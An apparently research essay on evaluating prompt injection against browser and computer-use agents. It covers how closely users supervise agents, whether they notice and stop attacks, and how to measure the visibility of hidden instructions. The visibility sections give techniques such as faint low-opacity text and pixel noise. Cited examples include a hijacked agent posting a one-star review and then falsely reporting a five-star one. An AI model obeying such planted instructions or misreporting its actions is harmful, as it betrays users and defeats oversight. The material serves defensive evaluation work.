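For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The participants rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never deliberately read its reasoning as it worked. When they did look, they mostly skimmed. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long.

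The developers had much more to say about reviewing the work afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would depend on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because these developers divided the work into small tasks. The agent finished each one quickly, so they could wait and check the result.

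Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who sought out heavy users. The study is good evidence that skilled people can supervise an agent without watching it, but its sample is a poor guide to how common that is.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then ran a survey. Of the 115 people in the survey, 107 answered the questions on supervision. They could choose more than one answer:

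| How respondents supervise agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that live monitoring is rare and the survey's finding that 69 per cent of respondents interrupt agents can both be true, because the survey covered what people do but not how often. Someone who stops an agent once a week and otherwise leaves it alone could choose both the first answer and the fourth. Anthropic's figure of one turn in eleven is also consistent with most users interrupting at some point. The studies also took place a year apart, so habits may have changed.

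About 70 per cent of respondents said they paid more attention when a task was important or risky, and 32 per cent said they paid less once the agent had proved reliable. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Another objected to permission requests because having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". A third felt that following the agent's reasoning too closely would make him a maintainer of AI instead of someone who benefits from it. Reviewers made similar complaints about Atlas, but these interviewees were describing their own work.

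Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' self-reports, and people may overstate their diligence. The survey also ended early for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission. This excluded a few of the people who might have supervised least, so users may pay less attention than the table suggests.

### From coding agents to agents that use a screen

None of these works measures how often people watch a browser or desktop agent. The nearest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, in which most participants said they wanted to leave the agent running. OpenAI could have collected better data, since watch mode has to detect when a user becomes inactive or leaves so that it can pause the agent. Counting those pauses would roughly estimate how often people stop watching on sensitive sites, but OpenAI's descriptions of the feature don't include a count.

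If an evaluator applied the coding results to browsers, they could overestimate or underestimate how closely users watch. Developers can usually undo a bad edit, so it makes sense for them to check afterwards. People might watch a browser agent more closely because they can't recall a sent email. But they might also watch less closely, because most people who ask an agent to book a hotel understand their tools less well than developers do, and Claude Code initially prompts developers to approve each action.

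People who give agents access to sensitive information may also be less inclined than others to watch them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. If browser users are similar, the most cautious people never start the sessions in which an attack could do the most damage.

### What an evaluator can assume in four kinds of session

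Without data on how often users watch, an evaluator can still use what is known about the product. The table gives, for each kind of session, an assumption about whether the user is watching that the evidence can support.

| Session | What the product settles | Defensible assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive site in watch mode | The page is open and the user has been active recently | A person is present and may be looking at the page |
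| Open side panel | The user can see both the page and the agent's messages | A person may or may not be watching, so the evaluator should report both |
| Background tab | The agent works out of the user's view | Nobody sees the page during the run, though the user may see a request or the final answer |
| Scheduled cloud run | The agent works on a remote computer whether or not the user is awake | Nobody sees the page, and the user sees only requests and the result |

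The perceptibility criterion is easiest to justify on a watched site, but even there the evaluator should check whether watch mode switches on, and when. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction in a hotel listing and then opens the user's bank account. Watch mode might start only at the bank, after the instruction has left the screen. The user could then see a strange payment but not the text that caused it, so hiding that text would not have helped the attacker. The evaluator should therefore assume that the user is watching only from the moment watch mode starts.

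A side panel makes watching easy but doesn't require it. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in Atlas worked in the user's current browsing session and reported back in the panel. The user could follow the page, read only the reports, or do neither. The coding studies found all of these habits, sometimes in the same person, so they give evaluators no basis for assuming any one of them. An evaluator who reports a single success rate for this kind of session is still assuming one, and should instead report separate rates for an attentive user and an absent one.

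When the agent works in a background tab, the evaluator can assume that the user doesn't see the page unless the product pauses the agent. A user who switches back halfway through sees only the page the agent has reached, so it makes no difference whether a planted notice was visible three pages earlier. What the agent writes in a request for approval or in its final answer matters much more.

A scheduled cloud run is the clearest case, because no user is watching and the attack doesn't need to be hidden from one. An evaluator who expects other visitors to report a conspicuous notice should name them in the threat model. The agent still requests approval for some actions, and an attack that ends in a payment should trigger a request. An instruction that only changes which hotel the agent recommends may not trigger one, and the user would wake up to an ordinary-looking answer.

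## Estimating whether a watching user notices and stops an attack

Watch mode can keep a user at the screen, but that user still has to notice something wrong, recognise it as a threat and stop the agent in time. A limited search found no study in which people watched a computer-use agent encounter a prompt injection. One may exist, and the most likely place to find it is *Comparing human oversight strategies for computer-use agents*, a 2026 working paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites. The available evidence comes from related situations, in which people supervised an agent on manipulative pages, filled in doctored forms themselves, worked with a hijacked assistant or reviewed faulty code.

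### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied the situation closest to the one an evaluator cares about. A dark pattern is a page design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make, for example with a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 websites modelled on well-known shops, social networks and video services, and put a different dark pattern on each.

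The researchers first sent six agents through the sites without supervision. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Then 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work, with its written plan in a panel beside the recording. The study counted letting the recording play as approval of the agent's actions and skipping it as disagreement. Participants could also pause, which stood in for the moments when a real agent asks for confirmation.

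The table gives the share of participants who avoided the manipulation on eight of the 16 sites, including all five where Operator had asked.

| Design | Working alone | Supervising Operator | Operator without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box that shares data | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
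| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Choice that leads somewhere unexpected | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Misleading claims about what other people did | 100% | 90.9% | Avoided it |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the design in 14 of 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the design under both conditions, and in the remaining two the supervisors did worse. Each percentage covers about 11 people, so the lower score for misleading claims is a difference of one person.

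The agent also accounts for some of the improvement. On the 11 designs that Operator had avoided by itself, participants averaged 98 per cent under supervision, but someone who approved everything would have done about as well if the recordings resembled the earlier runs. The five designs on which Operator had asked the user are a better test of the person. On those, the average rose from 33 per cent alone to 54 per cent under supervision, so people who were watching still let through almost half of the manipulations.

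Participants mostly intervened when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and otherwise tended to accept its choices. They often ended a task because the agent was behaving oddly, and so avoided a manipulation they had not identified.

Their attention also narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66 per cent of the time when supervising and 59 per cent when working alone. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

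If this holds for planted instructions, whether a user notices them depends on their position on the page as well as their legibility. A pop-up that the agent clicks is right where the user is looking. A user who is following the cursor through the date fields may miss the breakfast notice in the hotel description, even if it is in plain view.

### Why people watching a recording probably notice more

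These participants had agreed to supervise, and they sat in a video call with researchers for about an hour with nothing else to do. The recordings also left out the long waits during which an ordinary user's attention would wander.

Tang and colleagues withheld the study's purpose, but they followed every task with a questionnaire about whether the page was deceptive or covert. By the third or fourth questionnaire, a participant could probably have guessed what to look for. All 16 sites contained a manipulation, so a participant who suspected one was always right. A person who books hotels with an agent may see hundreds of harmless listings before seeing one with planted instructions.

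Participants also lost little by skipping, because none of them needed the things Operator was buying. A real user who stops the agent has to finish the booking by hand or start again.

Other features of the study could have lowered the rates. The personal details were fictional, so participants had less to lose than real users, and they couldn't scroll the page or take over from the agent. Dark patterns also resemble what people see every day on shopping sites. People might more readily notice a sentence addressed to AI booking assistants, because it is stranger than a countdown timer. The supervised rates probably still overestimate how alert ordinary users are, but people could notice a blatant injection more often than those rates.

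### Doing the task without an agent

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on the same altered pages in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*. They took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including airlines, health services and government offices, and altered each task with six types of attack, making 234 pages. Six agents worked through all of them. Each of the 39 participants did six tasks, one for each type of attack, which works out at one person per page.

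Participants acted as an invented man and had his details to hand, including his credit score and health insurance number. The researchers told them to protect this information as they would their own. The attack success rates were as follows:

| What the altered page did | Participants | Operator | Five other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed a privacy policy containing a harmful instruction | 89.7% | 17.9% | 41–74% |
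| Asked for private data irrelevant to the task | 74.4% | 7.7% | 18–77% |
| Linked to a phishing page | 38.5% | 0% | 3–38% |
| Switched on a paid membership by default | 76.9% | 74.4% | 87–100% |
| Used emotional pressure to sell a membership | 69.2% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Offered a link that froze the page | 10.3% | 0% | 0–18% |

The figures in the first row are based on different definitions of a victim. An agent counted as a victim if it carried out the instruction in the policy, for example by opening a phishing page and entering sensitive data. A person counted if they agreed to the policy and then entered sensitive data that the task did not require. Chen and colleagues repeatedly cite 97.4 per cent, which is the share of participants who agreed to the policy. Of those 38 people, 35 went on to enter the data.

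Some of the human figures also conflict. For the membership that was on by default, the paper's text gives a success rate of 35.90 per cent (14 of 39 people), while its results table gives 76.92 per cent (30 of 39). For emotional pressure, the text gives 66.67 per cent and the table 69.23 per cent, a difference of one person. A later poster by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, also titled *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, repeats the table's figures and omits the conflicting ones without mentioning a correction.

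The larger discrepancy affects Chen and colleagues' conclusion that people are much more cautious than agents about default settings, which they support with the 35.90 per cent figure. If the table is right, people did about as badly as Operator and only somewhat better than the other agents. The table's figure is more likely to be correct because the table appears in both versions, but evaluators shouldn't rely on either figure until the researchers resolve the discrepancy.

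Chen and colleagues also conclude that human oversight offers limited protection, and mention overtrust in agents' outputs. Their participants did the tasks themselves, with no agent to trust or supervise, so the success rates can't be directly converted into rates for supervisors. A person filling in a form has to look at every field, while someone watching an agent fill it in might not. But a supervisor isn't busy typing and might find it odd that the agent has left the airline's website.

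They do show that readable text doesn't guarantee that a user will notice an attack. The harmful instruction in the privacy policy was readable on the screen, yet nearly everyone agreed to the policy. An evaluator who excluded every attack with readable text would exclude this one. The participants' willingness to hand such tasks to an agent also didn't change significantly after the attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the participants weren't fully aware that they had encountered any.

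### Working with a hijacked assistant

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, did expose people to prompt injections through an agent. Their 303 participants worked on realistic tasks such as choosing a job candidate, handling email or examining a software project. They used a chat window and, where the task needed one, a working imitation of a program such as an email client. Five of the nine scenarios involved attacks on what the agent read, three on its memory and one on its tools. In one scenario, a note hidden in a CV could bias the agent's hiring advice.

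Only 8.6 per cent of participants (about 26 people) perceived an attack, and 2.7 per cent (about 8) identified it correctly, although 75.3 per cent felt confident that they could perceive risks from AI. Technical experts were often more susceptible than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

These rates probably underestimate how often a user watching a browser would notice an attack. A recruiter who receives biased advice from a chat assistant sees neither the hidden note nor any odd intermediate step, while a computer-use agent has to click and type in view of anyone watching. But most users in this experiment noticed nothing, even though they were taking part in the task and had a reason to care about its result.

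A user who merely feels uneasy can press stop, so the gap between 8.6 and 2.7 per cent is less worrying than it looks. But Li and colleagues found that people who were aware of a risk often did nothing to protect themselves. Security warnings didn't reliably help and often increased trust in the agent. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check.

### Silent faults and visible failures

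Dissanayake and colleagues examined more closely where a conscientious reviewer goes wrong. Each of their 36 participants did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent fault that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, which partly explains why they dealt with the visible failures so readily.

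They resolved only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each case got:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
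| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults by less direct routes.)

Most people who failed did so at an early step. Nearly everyone did some checking, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. Those who looked at the right kind of risk usually completed the remaining steps. Someone watching a browser would face a similar difficulty in knowing which of many ordinary-looking clicks to check more closely.

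Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded their pulse, but neither reliably showed who would catch a fault. People who resolved a fault seemed to move their eyes less overall, but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own misses. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Evaluators therefore can't rely on users' confidence or general measures of eye movement to tell whether they notice an attack, and have to check whether they caught it.

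Visible failures may also have made participants briefly more careful. They resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a user whose agent has worked well for a month is poorly prepared to catch the first attack.

Not all of this carries over from coding to watching an agent. The programmers could study the code for as long as they liked and run tests on it, which gave them a great advantage over someone watching an agent click. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of silent faults and beginners 17 per cent, but it isn't clear what the equivalent skill would be for a task like booking a hotel. Detection also depended heavily on the fault, with participants catching one 8 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent.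 Nobody designed these faults to deceive an alert reviewer, whereas an attacker can try many versions of an attack and keep the ones that people miss.

The importance of a signal does seem to carry over. For a planted instruction, that signal has to come from a security classifier or from what the agent reports and does.

### Hidden content and visible behaviour

Even if the hotel owner hides the breakfast instruction perfectly in the pixels of a photo, the agent still has to tick the breakfast box, and anyone watching can see it do so. More damaging attacks may be harder to overlook. Chen and colleagues show an agent based on Claude typing a fictitious driving licence number into a phishing website. A user could find that alarming without knowing why the agent did it.

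A watching user therefore has two chances to stop an attack. Let c be the chance of stopping it because of the injected content, and b the chance of stopping it because of what the agent does next. If the two are independent,

P(stop | watching) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − b).

Perfect hiding reduces c to zero but leaves b as it was, so it lowers the user's chance of stopping the attack by c(1 − b). With invented values of 0.3 for c and 0.5 for b, a watching user stops 65 per cent of visible attacks and 50 per cent of hidden ones. If the behaviour is so odd that b is 0.9, the figures are 93 and 90 per cent, and hiding hardly helps. (In reality the two chances are unlikely to be independent, because a user who has just read a suspicious line will watch the next click more closely.)

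Nobody has measured b for prompt injections, but the dark-patterns study gives some indication of it. Of the participants working alone, 70 per cent avoided paying for an extra item that had appeared in their basket, while 20 per cent dealt successfully with information disguised as irrelevant. The tasks differed in other ways and the groups were tiny, but it makes sense that people who skim a page's text would notice two items in a basket when they wanted one.

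An attacked agent can also behave normally. An agent that recommends the attacker's hotel opens a listing, reads it and writes an answer, just as it would without an attack. Here b is close to zero even for an attentive user, so hiding the text could make a real difference to whether the user notices the attack.

Some actions fall in between and look wrong only to somebody who is following the task. In an example from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the attacker got a shopping assistant to post a one-star review when the user had asked for five stars, and then to report that it had posted the five-star review. That assistant worked through software tools, so there was no screen to watch. If a browser agent did the same thing, a user could discover the one-star review by looking at the page but not by reading the report. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) adds that whether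 the final reply reveals an injection depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. On a screen, an agent that did return would briefly do something else and then carry on with the user's task.

This weakens the case for judging an attack by its content alone. If tests exclude visible text because a watching user would stop the attack, they should also exclude invisible text that makes the agent do something obviously odd. Evaluators who want to know whether a user would stop an attack would have to show people the whole run, including the agent's clicks.

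### How much time the user has

Seeing the agent misbehave helps only if the user can still prevent the harm. If the agent takes an irreversible action k steps after the first visible sign of trouble, and each step takes s seconds, the user has about k × s seconds to notice the sign, recognize the problem and stop the agent.

At the pace Futurism reported for Atlas, ten minutes to put three items in a basket, a user could read most of what was on the screen. But the agent's average pace matters less than how many steps remain after the first sign of an attack. Suppose each step takes four seconds and the user needs ten seconds to react. The sign then has to appear at least three steps before the harm. A ticked breakfast box probably meets that condition, because the agent still has to enter the guest's details and pay. An agent that has already attached a private file to an email may need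 only one more click to send it.

In Tang and colleagues' study, which used recordings, eight of the 22 participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to work out for themselves why the agent had made a choice, which takes time that a user watching a live agent may not have. Because participants could pause the recording, the study provides little evidence of whether they would have stopped a real agent before the damage was done.

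A user has even less time to notice and stop an attack when the agent carries out several actions in one turn, as Anthropic's framework allows. If the agent fills in and submits a form in one batch, the user may see the suspicious entry and the confirmation page almost at the same time.

Designers can give the user more time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that developers should build oversight into the product, with controls for pausing or taking over the agent and a confirmation step before irreversible or ambiguous actions. A confirmation request makes the agent wait, so the user's reaction speed no longer matters. Tang and colleagues' participants almost always looked at the agent's action when it asked, for example before it placed an order.

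They also almost always confirmed it. A request for payment can show the user that the total is too high, but the user has to judge the action without seeing the text that prompted it, as with Operator's approval requests.

Evaluators can measure part of this without recruiting participants. The log of a successful attack shows when the agent first departed from the user's task, when it took the irreversible action, and whether it asked for permission in between. If the action came a second after the departure and the agent didn't ask for permission, even a user who noticed everything would have been too late to stop it.

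## Measuring whether a person can see the injected content

A log can show whether a user had time to react to an attack, but not whether the user could have seen the injected content. Papers on attacks often judge that by a number computed from the pixels. These numbers are easy to compute, repeatable and useful for comparing versions of one attack, but they measure only the image. Whether somebody sees a change also depends on the display, the person and what the person is doing.

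### Four numbers computed from the image

Suppose the hotel owner alters the room photo, and let δ be the altered image minus the original. The simplest measure is the largest change to any pixel, known as the l-infinity norm:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Here δᵢ is the change to one colour value (red, green or blue) of one pixel. A bound of 16/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 16 of its 255 steps. The bound does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Random changes of 16 steps to scattered pixels satisfy it, and so does a sentence printed 16 steps darker than a white page.

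Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring changes, across and down the image:

TV(δ) = Σ |δ(x+1, y) − δ(x, y)| + |δ(x, y+1) − δ(x, y)|

If four pixels in a row all become 8 steps darker, the changes to neighbouring pixels don't differ, so the total variation is 0. If only the first and third become 8 steps darker, it is 24. The largest change is 8 steps in both cases. Total variation is therefore higher for grainy changes, but it can be low for a large, smooth stain that anybody would see.

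Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) comes closest to modelling a viewer. A program feeds both images to a neural network trained to recognise pictures and compares the network's internal responses:

LPIPS = Σₗ mean ‖wₗ(yₗ − y′ₗ)‖²

The terms yₗ and y′ₗ are the responses of layer l to the two images, scaled to a common length, and the mean runs over all positions in the image. The weights wₗ come from fitting the score to people's judgements of which images look alike. Those people compared small patches of photographs, so the fit may be poor for a page of text and buttons. Because the score averages over positions, an obvious change in one corner of a large page also adds little to it.

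For text, evaluators can use the contrast ratio from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for light reflecting off the screen. The ratio runs from 1 to 1 for identical colours to 21 to 1 for black on white, and the guidelines' minimum for ordinary text is 4.5 to 1. The formula ignores hue, so pure red text on a mid-grey background has a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 1, even though anyone with ordinary colour vision can see it.

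Text can also be invisible for reasons unrelated to colour. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on real websites, classes a prompt as not visible if the browser never renders it, or if the text is tiny, clipped, covered by something else or too close in colour to its background. Evaluators can run a checklist like this on a great many pages, and it detects hidden text that a contrast formula would miss. But it doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the text it classes as visible.

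### Black text at 3 per cent opacity

Suppose the owner prints the breakfast line in black at 3 per cent opacity on a white page. Opacity sets how much of the text colour the browser mixes into the background, so each pixel of the lettering gets the value

0.03 × 0 + 0.97 × 255 ≈ 247.

Screens store brightness on a curve, and undoing that curve gives the luminance:

L₂ = ((247/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.93

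The contrast ratio is then 1.05 / 0.98, or about 1.07 to 1, far below the accessibility rule's minimum of 4.5 to 1. That minimum exists so that people with weaker eyesight can read comfortably, so text that fails it isn't necessarily invisible. Most people can still read pale grey text at 2 to 1, for example.

Some researchers use opacity itself as the test. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, hide instructions to phone agents in faint overlay text. They treat 2 to 5 per cent opacity as "strictly invisible to human vision under normal viewing conditions", citing a detection threshold of about 5 per cent. The trouble is that the same opacity produces different changes with different colours:

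| Text at 3% opacity | Largest change, in steps of 255 | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black on white | 8 | 1.07 |
| Black on mid-grey | 4 | 1.06 |
| White on black | 8 | 1.05 |
| Light grey on white | 2 | 1.02 |
| Yellow on white | 8 | 1.005 |

At 3 per cent opacity on a white background, black text lowers the red, green and blue values by 8 steps each, while yellow text lowers only the blue value and so barely alters the luminance. An evaluator who knows only the opacity can't tell how much the text changes the luminance.

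Thick, large letters are also easier to see than thin, small ones of the same colour, which is why the accessibility guidelines accept a contrast ratio of 3 to 1 for large text. Visibility depends on the display and the room lighting as well. A badly adjusted monitor may show pixel values of 247 and 255 as the same white, while a good one in a dim room may show the line faintly but clearly.

A test with people casts further doubt on 5 per cent opacity as a general limit. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) put text at the top of a phone app in a colour 12 steps away from the background. Black text on white differs from the page by the same amount at just under 5 per cent opacity, though the comparison is rough because the app's background may not have been white. When the researchers told 186 people where to look in a screenshot, 37.1 per cent could not see the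 text and about 21.5 per cent could make it out only after zooming in or raising the brightness. The remaining 41 per cent or so apparently saw it without doing either, so the text was not imperceptible.

Zhang and colleagues apply a looser standard elsewhere in their paper. When they add text to a stored screenshot at 20 per cent opacity, they claim only that it is inconspicuous enough for people to miss during a brief inspection. Black text on white at that opacity has a contrast ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The claim depends heavily on the inspection being brief.

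### Two verdicts on the same attack

Two papers disagree about whether people can see WebInject, an attack by Wang and colleagues that adds optimised noise to a page's pixels. Wang and colleagues call the noise imperceptible. Their default bound is 16/255, and they note that earlier work generally considers changes up to that size stealthy. *MIRAGE*, which presents a rival attack that alters a single image on the page, describes WebInject's full-screen noise as "easy to detect by the user".

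The bound can't explain the disagreement, since *MIRAGE* also limits its pixel noise to 16/255 (although it changes the image in other ways that this limit doesn't cover). *MIRAGE* supports its verdict with two computed scores, which are supposed to be lower when the change is less visible, and a test in which people chose the more malicious-looking of two screenshots. EIA, in the second row, is an attack that puts text on the page.

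| Attack | LPIPS | Total variation | Times people chose it over MIRAGE as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject | 0.275 | 0.066 | 55 of 60 |
| EIA | 0.209 | 0.035 | 58 of 60 |
| Pop-up | 0.093 | 0.041 | 52 of 60 |
| MIRAGE | 0.068 | 0.037 | Not applicable |

These figures come from competing researchers who could not get WebInject's code, so they rebuilt the attack and left out the part that adapts it to several monitors. If their version looks coarser than the original, the comparison is unfair to Wang and colleagues.

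Even if the reported scores are correct, they are a poor guide to what people see. *MIRAGE* describes pop-ups as highly conspicuous, yet the pop-up's LPIPS score is about a third of WebInject's. EIA has the lowest total variation in the table, but people picked it out 58 times in 60. Averaging may explain part of this. *MIRAGE* alters a region of roughly 300 by 300 pixels, which is about a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot. If the researchers scored whole screenshots, noise over the full page would count about ten times as much as the same noise inside that region.

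Both descriptions of WebInject could still be accurate, because the two papers used different resolutions. Wang and colleagues' default was a 27-inch 4K monitor, whereas *MIRAGE* fixed all screenshots at 720p. If a 720p screenshot fills the width of the same monitor, each of its pixels is three times as wide as a 4K pixel, so the specks would be coarser and easier to see.

The background probably matters too. *MIRAGE* reports that its attack can leave a noticeable patch on a plain, light background, and it recommends dark, complex images for hiding the changes. Many web pages are mostly plain and light, so a bound that researchers adopted for photographs may be too loose for them. Neither group tested this by showing people a clean page next to a WebInject page.

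### Tests with people

An evaluator can test visibility in several ways, and the result depends on how much the participants know. In order from strictest to most lenient:

| Test | What participants know | Grade that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the altered page with the clean one, side by side | One of the two has a change | Imperceptible, with room to spare |
| Search a single page | Something may be hidden on it | Imperceptible |
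| Do a real task, then answer questions | Nothing about an attack | Inconspicuous |

The side-by-side test is stricter than the definition of "imperceptible" requires, because a real user never has the clean page for comparison. If participants do no better than guessing, the evaluator has good evidence that the change is imperceptible under those conditions. Someone who sees only the altered page may still not notice the change, even if participants in the test do better than guessing.

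*MIRAGE* ran a side-by-side test without the clean page. Each of 30 people saw ten pairs of screenshots, with MIRAGE on one side and another attack on the other, and had to say which looked malicious. The result shows that WebInject looked more malicious than MIRAGE, but not that a user would notice either one alone. Even an obvious attack could seem stealthy in this test if it were paired with a more obvious one. *MIRAGE* also reports that people flagged its own attack only 8 times across all trials, but 8 is the count for the pop-up comparison alone, and the total in its results table is 22 of 300.

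In a search test, some participants should get a page with no injected content, because people who expect to find something will often report something even when nothing is there. When Li and colleagues first showed their screenshot, before saying where to look, 88.7 per cent of participants reported nothing abnormal. The other 21 or so mentioned things such as a missing back button or an odd layout, but nobody mentioned the hidden text. Counting every reported problem as a detection would have given a detection rate of 11 per cent instead of zero.

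The evaluator should also ask separately whether people saw anything and whether they could read it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for sound in *Piggybacking on Perception*, a study of spoken instructions played over a user's voice. They separate attacks that people cannot hear, attacks they hear but can hardly make out, and attacks they hear but may not understand, such as speech in a foreign language. Someone who sees a grey smear above the hotel's name on a screen has detected a change but hasn't learned that it contains an instruction. That person may still become suspicious, so the smear isn't imperceptible even if nobody can read it.

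Testing whether people notice the injected content unprompted is the most relevant test for a watching user, and the hardest to run. The evaluator can't mention hidden content until the participant has finished the task. The evaluator should then ask an open question, such as whether anything on the page seemed unusual, before showing the injected content and asking whether the participant remembers it. Each participant can provide only one clean result, because anyone who has answered these questions will look for hidden text on the next page.

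Li and colleagues ran a similar test with nine people, who used the altered app on their own phones. All nine finished their task without noticing the text. Two could faintly see it when told where to look. But the participants were operating the app by hand, and someone watching an agent may look at different parts of the screen.

None of these three tests can establish that content is plausible. A different paper also called *MIRAGE*, which covers phone agents and content posted by other users, has people rate interface quality from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These ratings test whether the injected content fits the look of the app. To find out whether people accept the breakfast notice as genuine, an evaluator would also have to ask them who they think wrote it and whether they would expect a booking assistant to obey it.

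### What it means when nobody notices

Suppose 20 people watch an agent book a room and none of them notices the planted line. If the true noticing rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Even if none of 20 participants notices the line, as many as 14 per cent of users might. This figure is a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of participants gives nearly the same answer. If no participant notices the line, an evaluator needs 59 participants to bring the bound below 5 per cent and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

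Li and colleagues report that none of their 195 participants spontaneously noticed the text, but that total combines two quite different tests: 186 people looked at a screenshot and nine used the app. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the share of people who would notice is about 1.6 per cent for the screenshot test and about 28 per cent for the app test. The app test is closer to real use, but with only nine people it gives much weaker evidence.

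Side-by-side tests need more people, because someone who sees no difference still guesses correctly half the time. If 10 of 20 participants choose the altered page, everyone may have been guessing, but the true share of correct answers could be as high as 70 per cent. That would happen if 40 per cent of people saw the change and the rest guessed. An evaluator would need roughly 140 people, with half of them correct, to lower the upper limit on the share who see the change from 40 per cent to 14.

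All of these figures assume independent results, but *MIRAGE*'s 300 comparisons came from only 30 people. A participant who has learned to recognise one kind of noise will probably recognise it again, so the comparisons carry less information than one answer each from 300 people. The bounds also apply only to the page that participants saw. A grey line that 59 people miss on one hotel page could still stand out on a page with a different background.

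### What a report should state

A claim about visibility needs enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test:

- The report should give the display's model, size, resolution and brightness, and describe the lighting in the room. Wang and colleagues simulated two of their five monitors by applying the monitors' colour profiles in software. That reproduces the screenshot an agent would receive, but not how the page looks to a person sitting in front of the monitor.
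- The report should give the zoom level, although enlarging the page doesn't help everyone. At six times the normal size, 35.5 per cent of Li and colleagues' participants still could not see the text.
- Viewing time can decide the result. *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* (2025) considers strict imperceptibility unrealistic for phone agents and aims for brief exposure instead, by displaying the injected text for a single step of the agent's run. Participants who could study a screenshot of that step would find the text easily, whereas someone watching the phone might miss it.
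- The report should quote the instructions to participants word for word, because "use this app", "tell us if anything looks wrong" and "find the hidden text" are different tests.
- Participants may see the live screen, a screenshot or a reduced video of the agent's browser. Shrinking a 4K screen to 720p merges nine pixels into one, which averages away much of the random noise and can make small type unreadable, while the agent may still receive the full-sized image. A screenshot can also show more than the live screen does, since it includes content that a phone's camera cutout hides from the user.

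A usable claim about the grey line among the cancellation terms might be that 60 people watched an agent book a room on a 14-inch laptop at normal zoom, with the page in view for 20 seconds, and none of them mentioned the line. That would put the noticing rate under those conditions below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. It would support calling the line inconspicuous in that setting, but not imperceptible, because nobody asked the 60 people to look for it.

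## Hiding text from people but not from agents, and what it costs the attack

An instruction hidden from users helps the hotel owner only if the agent can still read it. Making text harder for people to see often makes it harder for models to read, so hiding an instruction may lower the attack's success rate. If the drop is very small, a test limited to hidden attacks leaves out little, because attackers can hide their text anyway. If the drop is large, the test produces success rates far below those that visible text would achieve against the same agent when nobody is watching.

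Let Aᵥ be the attack success rate with visible text and Aₕ the rate with hidden text. The share of its success that the attack loses by hiding is

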